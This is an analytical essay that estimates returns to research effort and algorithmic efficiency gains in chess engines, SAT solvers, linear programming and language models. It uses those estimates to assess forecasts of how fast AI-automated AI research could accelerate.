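The data provide some evidence that testing contributes to progress. A model in which the number of tests has no effect fits significantly worse than one that includes it (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the one that included tests predicted the rest slightly better. But volunteers may donate more computer time when the project is going well, so some of the association could come from progress leading to more testing. Erdil and colleagues could not correct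 for that.

The value of 0.83 also depends on the formula used to convert Elo into efficiency, which assumes that a doubling of compute adds 99 points throughout. Changing the conversion multiplies r in the model by the same factor as the logarithm of the efficiency gain. A doubling adds 131 points in Stockfish's ten-second games, which would make r about 0.6, and 73 points in its one-minute games, which would make r about 1.1. Whether r for chess research is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends partly on the length of the test games.

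Research effort here is also largely machine time, because each test consists of thousands of games. The estimate therefore measures the return on experiments at least as much as the return on human thought. It is little help in predicting what would happen with ten times as many programmers but the same number of computers.

### Four estimates from one growth rate each

For the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate for efficiency. They measured effort by the number of authors who published on each subject. Because they had so little data, they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of values for r and narrows it to those that fit the growth rate well. The starting range had a median of 1 and ran from 0.027 to 37.5.

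| Area and period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Long-run effect of ten times the effort, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.542 | 1.279 to 6.897 | 3,500 times |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.583 | 0.459 to 3.673 | 38 times |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.437 | 0.821 to 2.420 | 27 times |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.077 | 0.245 to 3.095 | 12 times |

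Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and efficiency here means how little experience it needs rather than how little compute.

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT excludes 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, reports that none of the four is significantly above 1. This contradicts the paper's interval for SAT.

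That interval deserves little weight, though, because nobody measured the growth rate behind it. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate from Moore's law, the rule that computing hardware doubles in capability about every two years, and a statement in the abstract of the time-leap experiment that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. This implies that software improved about 1,400-fold over 21 years. The experiment showed only that the software gain exceeded the ratio of the two machines' speeds. In Koch and colleagues' tests of optimisation software, which also ran on one core, hardware became only about 20 times faster between 2001 and 2020. If SAT software improved by only that much, the ratio of growth rates would fall from 4.2 to about 1.8, and the interval would probably include 1. I also find it hard to believe that ten times as many researchers would eventually make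 SAT solvers 3,500 times as efficient.

The rate for computer vision comes from a statistical model, and *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the doubling time. Across that interval, the ratio of growth rates would range from about 0.5 to 3.3. The table's interval for r is narrower, apparently because it was calculated as if the doubling time were exactly nine months.

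The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters as much. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work also involved deep learning (neural networks with many layers). By their figures, this group grew by about 90% a year. The total number of computer vision researchers surely grew more slowly, and using it would have raised r. They warn that narrow measures can grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a narrow count leaves out neighbouring fields that contribute ideas, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing.

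For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the Bayesian medians are also almost the same as the simple ratios of growth rates, 1.45 and 1.66. For Stockfish, that ratio was too high by a factor of almost three. If it were too high by the same factor in the other four areas, only SAT would remain above 1. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error elsewhere, but one growth rate isn't enough to estimate its size. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other four.

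For comparison, r for the whole US economy is about 0.25 by the same kind of analysis. Even with 67 years of data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

### Research effort that includes computers

Estimates of r for AI laboratories are close to 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the logarithm of efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, based mainly on the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Dividing this by the growth rate of OpenAI's staff, 0.85 a year, gives an r of about 1.1.

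But AI researchers also have far more compute for experiments than they used to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that existing estimates of r come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they may credit research with gains that only the extra compute made possible. A calculation based on staff numbers is open to this problem because it leaves out compute. The regressions on compute by Thompson and colleagues may have the opposite problem, since they left out research effort and may have attributed its gains to compute.

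*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes measuring the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in researchers, in compute for experiments and in compute for running AI models that help with research, weighted by a laboratory's spending on each. If compute has grown faster than staff, this gives a lower r than counting researchers alone. The estimate of r also depends on problem size. The paper cites algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times a year for the largest. For the same research effort, the second rate gives an r 2.3 times as high as the first.

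### Why hardware and software keep similar pace

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews studies of linear programming, SAT solving, games and deep learning, and finds that better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. The similarity is odd, because large companies with huge factories produce the hardware, while many small groups working on separate problems produce the algorithms.

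One explanation is that bigger machines let researchers test more ideas. Stockfish's developers, for example, test changes to the chess engine by playing many games, because chance has a large effect on each result. That effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so a change worth half as many points takes about four times as many games to detect. As the remaining improvements get smaller, the developers need more compute to find them. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is an extreme version of this idea, with compute for experiments as the only input to research on algorithms.

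Another explanation is that some ideas help only at large scale, so people adopt them when machines become large enough. The number field sieve was faster than its predecessor only for numbers of about 125 digits or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but only fairly small gains otherwise. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model trained on a limited supply of chips, also work best at large scale.

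Swap experiments can help tell these explanations apart. An idea should work on an old machine if big machines merely helped people find it, but not if it helps only at scale. Christiano's estimate that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute suggests that much of the progress in chess would have worked on the old machines. Programmers may have needed modern computers to discover it, or they may just have needed twenty more years. The much larger gain at modern ratings includes ideas that help only at scale.

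Much of the similarity may also be due to chance and selection. Reviews of the subject cite the same few studies, which cover problems where software had improved enough to attract attention. In Sherry and Thompson's broader survey, just under half of the problem families had hardly improved, and 14% had improved far faster than any hardware. Comparing orders of magnitude also makes quite different gains look alike. For Grötschel's production-planning model, the speedup from algorithms was 43 times the speedup from hardware, but it made up only 61% of the total orders of magnitude. Shares near a half are therefore easy to find, and I doubt they need a common explanation.

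### Hanson's prediction

In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson favoured the first explanation, that better hardware drives better algorithms. By then, single processor cores were improving more slowly than before, but the number of cores in a machine kept growing. He therefore predicted that progress would slow for serial algorithms, which carry out one step after another, but not for parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many cores. He expected parallel algorithms to slow as well once parallel hardware did.

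There seems to be no published test of this prediction, and the evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Consistent with the prediction, Bixby found that the standard methods for linear programming barely improved after 2004, around when clock speeds stopped rising quickly, and that some of the later gains came from running barrier methods on several cores. Serial SAT solvers don't obviously fit the prediction, since the SAT Museum found a clear jump between 2016 and 2020.

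The prediction also doesn't clearly follow from the idea that big machines help people test ideas, because parallel hardware can speed up research on serial algorithms too. A developer can test a serial program on a thousand cores at once by giving each core a different formula or chess game. The prediction follows more directly if hardware helps by making new kinds of algorithm worth running, a possibility Hanson also raised. A proper test would take successive serial and parallel programs written from well before 2005 to the present, time them on the same problems and the same machine, and check whether the serial ones fell behind. It would also need a record of how much compute the developers had for their own experiments.

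## Efficiency gains in neural networks measured the same way

For a neural network, the fixed result P is a test score, and C(P) is the number of operations needed to train a network to that score. The test may be a benchmark, such as a set of exam questions. Researchers also use the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown, uses AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, as its baseline. By 2019 researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 72% a year. AlexNet's accuracy was modest by 2019 standards, so this comparison resembles Christiano's first match, in which the new program only has to do as well as the old one.

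Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year for efficiency gains, and estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

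### Two estimates from December 2025

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods raise the intercept b of the line that relates capability to the logarithm of compute, and the saving depends on the slope k. To estimate k, one needs models that differ in training compute but share the same methods and data. Ho and his co-authors had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives

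$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because its k is smaller, which means that compute helps less and better methods must explain more of the progress. The full range is from 1 to 50. Ho and his co-authors are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

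In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a more direct method. He combined estimates of training compute with an average score over ten benchmarks. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year on his weighted average. His overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

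Some of these lines depend on very few models. Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The fitted rate at that level was 30,000-fold a year, but training methods had not become ten times better in a week. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one other inefficient model. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely, but he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Their forecasts were also similar, with Scher expecting the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026 and Shah expecting about 13-fold.

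### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach a known level of capability with less training compute. They can use the earlier model to do this, for example through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Christiano excluded large opening books from his chess matches because they would also have brought in uncounted computation. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because anyone catching up will use whatever models exist.

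Scher's period, 2023 to 2025, also includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These save training compute partly by using more compute on each answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. But it costs more to run, because its answers are much longer. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which takes the length of the answers into account. That price fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and for competition, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

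The 2024 estimate has a different weakness. It assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Benchmarks also tend to overstate progress, since developers can train for the tests.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a new best guess in the Epoch AI article that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He found this hard to explain because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have designs that look fairly similar. They came out almost six years apart, so growth of tenfold a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient.

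Better data may account for part of the difference. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

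Those factors multiply to 44, but changing both produced a measured gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han warn that the gain from data may be smaller for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without learning less from better material. They also left out text written by other models, and the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

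| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
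| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Overall guess, all stages of training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

### Replacing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The group trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), then replaced its components one at a time with mostly older alternatives. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

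| Component | Newer version | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in range | RMSNorm before each block | RMSNorm after each block | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the words | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied to each block's intermediate values | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
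| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of adjustments | Cosine | Two others | under 1.05 |

The changes made since 2017, which don't include the optimiser, improve efficiency less in combination than their separate gains imply. Multiplying the separate figures predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all the changes together showed only a 1.33-fold gain. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. A component designed for one network may do badly in another, so testing it there can exaggerate how much its replacement helped.

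They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier pieces, while a transformer uses all the earlier pieces directly when processing each new one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a factor of 21.7.

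Some improvements are hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. These were a factor of 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into pieces, 3 for better data, and about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. With these included, the total gain is about 76-fold. If the full gain were 22,000-fold, a factor of 290 would still be unexplained.

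### How the transformer's gain grows with compute

Their explanation is that the transformer's gain depends on scale. They trained LSTMs of increasing size, up to about 20 million parameters, and transformers up to about 29 million. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss because no model can predict text perfectly. The remaining loss fell steadily as training compute C increased. It was 74.9C<sup>−0.089</sup> for a transformer with 2017-style components and 39.7C<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. The modern transformer's exponent was −0.093, close to that of the 2017-style transformer, so the later components barely changed how performance scales.

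Suppose the 2017-style transformer uses compute C and the LSTM needs G times as much to reach the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.089/0.067-1} \approx 0.000077\,C^{0.328}$$

| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 14 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 130 |
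| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,400 |

A thousandfold increase in compute raises the gain nearly tenfold. The last row uses the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The paper gives 1,309 for that amount of compute, using unrounded exponents. Like the number field sieve, the transformer became more valuable as people attempted larger calculations.

Gundlach and colleagues divide the factor of 1,309 between the transformer and a later change in how developers allocate compute. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following that advice would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that both should grow equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Switching from LSTMs to transformers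 sized by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and the Chinchilla correction gives a further 3.7-fold gain. The other improvements, including mixture of experts, give another 2.6-fold gain.

The total gain is a factor of about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer contributes 72% of it, the rebalancing of data and model size 16%, and everything else 12%. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times this total. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises an earlier version of the study, which attributed 91% of the gain to the two scale-dependent changes because it extrapolated to the larger compute of 2025.

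Progress looks much slower with compute held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses the earlier version's figures for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every seven months. For training runs held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of algorithmic progress at about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware over the same time.

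### Objections to the study

Epoch AI points out that the earlier version extrapolated gains at 10<sup>23</sup> operations from experiments that stopped at 10<sup>18</sup>, or below 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs. The revised version tests how much this matters. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations kept fixed, the total gain could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range, so I trust that finding much more than the figure of 3,360.

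The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design and tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one, but they accept that much more tuning might narrow the gap.

Forethought argues that the study understates scale dependence. The study treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but later studies found a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations or a twentyfold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>, and in both cases the gain grew with compute. The revised study responds that these better ways of scaling came after 2023, when its account ends.

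Data is a more serious gap, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and left it out of their total. If the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured held at larger scale, data alone could more than account for the missing factor of 6.5. Data might also help explain why, as Epoch AI notes, AI models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement.

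### The transformer as a single-paper gain

The transformer came from a single 2017 paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its efficiency gain at about 77-fold for a model trained with the compute of a typical notable model that year. They cite two other estimates, one of 60-fold and one of 20- to 50-fold. The gain is far larger than that of any other component they tested, and larger than the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI reports for the first reasoning models on some benchmarks.

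The several-hundredfold gain in 2023 is harder to credit to that paper. According to the fitted curves, the 2017 design produces this gain given enough compute, much as the fast Fourier transform's gain grew with later computers. But nobody trained the 2017 design unchanged at that scale. Patel and Han argue that later work on models was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and getting around limits on memory and speed. Such work looks almost worthless when tested on a small model, where these problems don't arise.

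So I would count the transformer as a single-paper gain of 20 to 80 times, and treat the rest as shared with later papers and bigger machines. Even the full 1,309-fold gain is about three orders of magnitude, far fewer than the 20 orders that Christiano's commenter had in mind.

### Finding new methods with small experiments

The transformer's advantage is easy to see in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which are 2017 GPUs. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations the gain was already about 14-fold, and they could measure the difference in slope. A small team could have discovered that transformers were better, but it would have had to rely on extrapolation to estimate how much the advantage would grow with more compute.

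Small experiments would have been a poor guide to rebalancing data and model size. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives only about a 1.2-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Kaplan's team ran scaling experiments but got the balance wrong, partly because its models were too small.

Some methods may not work at all below a certain scale. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model learns from its own successes, so it has to solve some of the problems before training can help. Forethought reports that small models' performance also levels off much lower with this kind of training, though nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute. Epoch AI similarly says that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2.

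Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Filtering out poor text may be an example. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering useful with little compute and harmful with enough of it. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on data by training models on many different collections and seeing which collection works best. Running these tests on small models would take little compute, but some of the collections that worked best would fail on large models.

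Forethought goes further and argues that large experiments make new methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would need less skill to notice it. That seems right for methods whose gain grows with scale, but someone still has to think of them and build them.

All of this evidence comes from years when compute was growing quickly. As a more direct test, Epoch AI suggests observing what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute.

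## Whether one domain can stand in for AI as a whole

Nobody has yet seen how AI progresses when compute stays fixed, or when AI systems do most of the research. To estimate this, forecasters use numbers from fields with longer records, such as chess and SAT solving, but people disagree about whether they should.

### Three views of the comparison

In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano said that if doubling research effort doubled performance in a few different fields, he would take that as evidence that neural networks behave similarly. If such returns turned out to be very rare, he would doubt that they could last in neural networks, even if they had held for the first few factors of ten. On this reasoning, chess is one of many things that programmers have tried to improve, and its methods don't have to resemble those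 of AI research. If several of these things behave alike, the next one probably will too. He also expected someone who learns facts about many fields to predict a new one better than someone who finds a reason to dismiss each of them.

The commenter who opposed him rightly pointed out that people call a chess program AI, a factoring program mathematics and a sorting program computer science mostly because different university departments work on them. The shared label is therefore no reason to place transformative AI near chess on the scale from compute-limited to algorithm-limited fields, and more precise measurements of chess don't provide a reason either.

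A third view is that mature optimisation fields resemble AI research only weakly. In SAT solving or linear programming, many specialists refine solutions to a fixed problem. AI researchers can also make progress by changing the problem, for example by training a model to predict text when they want it to answer questions. On this view, younger fields would be better guides. But much work on neural networks is also refinement, and the older fields have had large changes of approach, such as clause learning and the number field sieve.

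Progress can follow the same pattern even when methods differ. Hippke reported in the same discussion that the neural chess engine Leela gains rating points from extra compute much as conventional engines do. It does slightly better than they do with a lot of compute and worse with little.

### Selection in both directions

If the commenter is right about selection, problems with a huge breakthrough should be missing from the long records. Cryptographers abandoned discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic after the breakthrough, so that record ended. The search-tree problem had its fast method within a year, so it never had a long record. A search for decades of smooth data will miss both problems.

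Case studies are also biased in the opposite direction, as Grace worried, because few people would write a history of one of the many stagnant problem families in Sherry and Thompson's survey. Chess, SAT solving, integer programming and factoring all lie between these families and the ones with enormous jumps, so the usual case studies leave out both extremes. Their average could be too high or too low, but they almost certainly make fields look more alike than they are.

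The need for data on research effort introduces a further bias. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whom Erdil and colleagues quote, chose cases for a study of research productivity mainly by whether they could measure both the ideas and the research behind them. They left out the falling price of light because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not construct a matching measure of research effort. Choosing cases this way favours fields that rely on their own ideas, and makes it easy to miss jumps that come from other fields. Such jumps happen even in chess, where the largest recent one came from shogi.

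### Rates, jumps and scale

A field can be a good guide to some features of AI progress but not others. The features that matter most to forecasters are the average rate, the size of the jumps, and how gains depend on scale.

Average rates of progress differ widely between domains. Better software made linear programming solvers about 12% more efficient a year between 2001 and 2020, while Stockfish gained 55% a year and language models about 200%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes some fields of computer science as stagnating while others improve rapidly.

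Rates differ just as much within AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects OpenAI's estimates of how quickly training efficiency doubled. The doubling time was 16 months in image recognition, four to six months in translation, four months in Go and 25 days in the video game Dota. At the Dota rate, efficiency would rise about 25,000-fold in a year. The estimates for translation and games are rougher and cover shorter periods, but they show that another AI task is not obviously a safer stand-in for AI as a whole than chess.

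Jumps also vary widely when measured in compute. Stockfish's first neural version was worth a factor of two to three, version 6.5 of CPLEX a factor of ten, and the transformer a factor of 20 to 80. They vary less when measured in years of each field's normal progress, at about two years for Stockfish, three and a half for CPLEX, and three to four for the transformer. This may be a coincidence, and the discrete-logarithm papers don't fit the pattern, since they achieved far more than four years of normal progress. Still, a forecaster who uses a jump in one field to predict the size of one in another should probably measure it in years rather than as a ratio of compute.

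The pattern most likely to carry over between domains is that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They grew with problem size or available compute in Fourier transforms, factoring, SAT solving, integer programming, chess and language models, which otherwise have little in common. The strength of the effect varies, and there are exceptions, such as filtering of training text that helps small models but may harm large ones. Other fields therefore give good reason to expect that gains from a future AI method will depend on scale, but they don't show how strongly.

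### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy innovation

The size of jumps was a central issue in a long argument that Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected AI to improve as most technologies do, through many small innovations by many groups that learn from one another, so no single group would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might separate weak AI from extremely capable AI, so one project could cross the gap quickly, especially once its system began to improve itself.

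According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013, using chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress as AI improves AI. He expected it to last "months or years, or days or seconds".

Stockfish mostly supports Hanson, since its developers made most of their progress through tiny patches. But its history shows that years of smooth progress don't rule out a jump. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model that allows for sudden jumps. When they left out the 2020 switch to neural evaluation, the fitted model came close to one with no jumps. Even when they included the switch, simulated histories rarely contained a jump like the real one. A forecaster relying on the engine's record in 2019 would have seen no reason to expect that jump.

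The two men also disagreed about who benefits from a jump, which depends on more than the jump's size. Yu Nasu's network for shogi and the transformer were both public, so competitors could adopt them quickly. A smaller advance that one company kept secret might put it further ahead than a larger one that everybody could copy.

### The case for a method that needs far less compute

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, renewed Yudkowsky's side of the argument in 2025. He expects the most powerful systems to come from a method that nobody has found yet, rather than from larger language models. He thinks the human brain shows that such a method exists and needs far less training compute. He also thinks that once researchers had the method partly working, they would need very little further research to get from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability.

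Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and assumes that developers will need about 10<sup>28</sup> to train the first AI able to take over AI research. This suggests that the saving could be about 10,000-fold, with a range from 100 to a million. The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, but evolution can't have stored much knowledge in the human genome, which holds at most about a billion bits. Evolution's long search is more like the research that goes into a method than the compute that goes into training.

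Scale dependence strengthens Byrnes's case. Users of the fast Fourier transform had to wait for bigger machines to get most of its benefit, but a new AI method would arrive when huge computers already existed. If the method's advantage grew with compute, its discoverers might get most of it at once.

The history of other methods counts against his claim that little research would remain. Clause learning, the number field sieve and the dual simplex method took between five and nearly 40 years to become strong general methods. The brain proves that an efficient learner is possible, but not that anyone will find one soon. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, as Forethought notes, so a similar algorithm might run poorly on existing chips.

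None of this refutes Byrnes's argument, because records from chess or SAT solving can show how often new methods start out weak, but not whether a particular undiscovered method would. His argument is mainly a reason to allow for outcomes that no trend would predict.

### How forecasts use returns to research

Most quantitative forecasts don't address new methods and instead extrapolate from r, the returns to research effort. Forethought's first report, from March 2025, explains r with an imaginary AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months, so progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two copies need a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker. The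 dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets r to 1.25 by default and cites the estimates for fields such as computer vision and chess. Forethought's first report also derived a value of about 4 from Sherry and Thompson's survey, by dividing the median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. The report advised treating this value with great caution. The 28% applies to problems with a billion items. For a thousand items the median is 6%, and the same division gives 0.9, so the survey can yield an r above or below 1 depending on the problem size.

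In its second report, from August 2025, Forethought starts with an estimate from computer vision, which it considers the best data, although Epoch AI gave more weight to Stockfish. Forethought then adjusts the estimate five times. The last column below applies the same proportional changes to the chess estimate.

| Step | From computer vision | From chess |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate of r | 1.4 | 0.83 |
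| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Further gains come after pre-training | 4 | 2.4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 1.8 |
| No larger machines offer new, easy improvements | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Forethought uses a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Starting from chess gives an r below 1, but the adjustments matter as much as the starting point. The fourth adjustment multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of two doubling times for image recognition. That ratio may not apply to chess, and without it the chess estimate is about 1.3.

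The third adjustment is also debatable. In Forethought's equations, compute for experiments contributes half of research input. If that compute had been growing as fast as the research workforce, holding it constant would cut r by half rather than by a quarter, and the final value would be about 0.8. Forethought chose the smaller cut because the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and researchers can't run more of those than before.

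### The forecast with r taken from chess

Forethought's model begins when AI takes over the research and software progress becomes eight times as fast. At the recent pace, software doubled in efficiency every three months, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes longer or shorter than the previous one by the factor

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

where p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. The median value of p is 0.3. The table shows how long a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings, would take with different values of r. At the recent pace it would take five years.

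| Source of r | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, using ten-second games | 0.6 | 15% longer | 38 months |
| Chess, published estimate | 0.83 | 5% longer | 12 months |
| Chess, using one-minute games | 1.1 | 2% shorter | 6 months |
| Forethought's median | 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5.5 months |
| SAT solving | 3.5 | 14% shorter | 2.6 months |

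These figures hold r constant, while the full model lowers it as software approaches a limit, so they somewhat overstate the speed of progress. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Three years of progress corresponds to 24 doublings, which would take about six months with r at 1.2 but nearly 16 months with the published chess estimate. With the chess estimate, the median forecast would therefore not reach three years of progress within one year.

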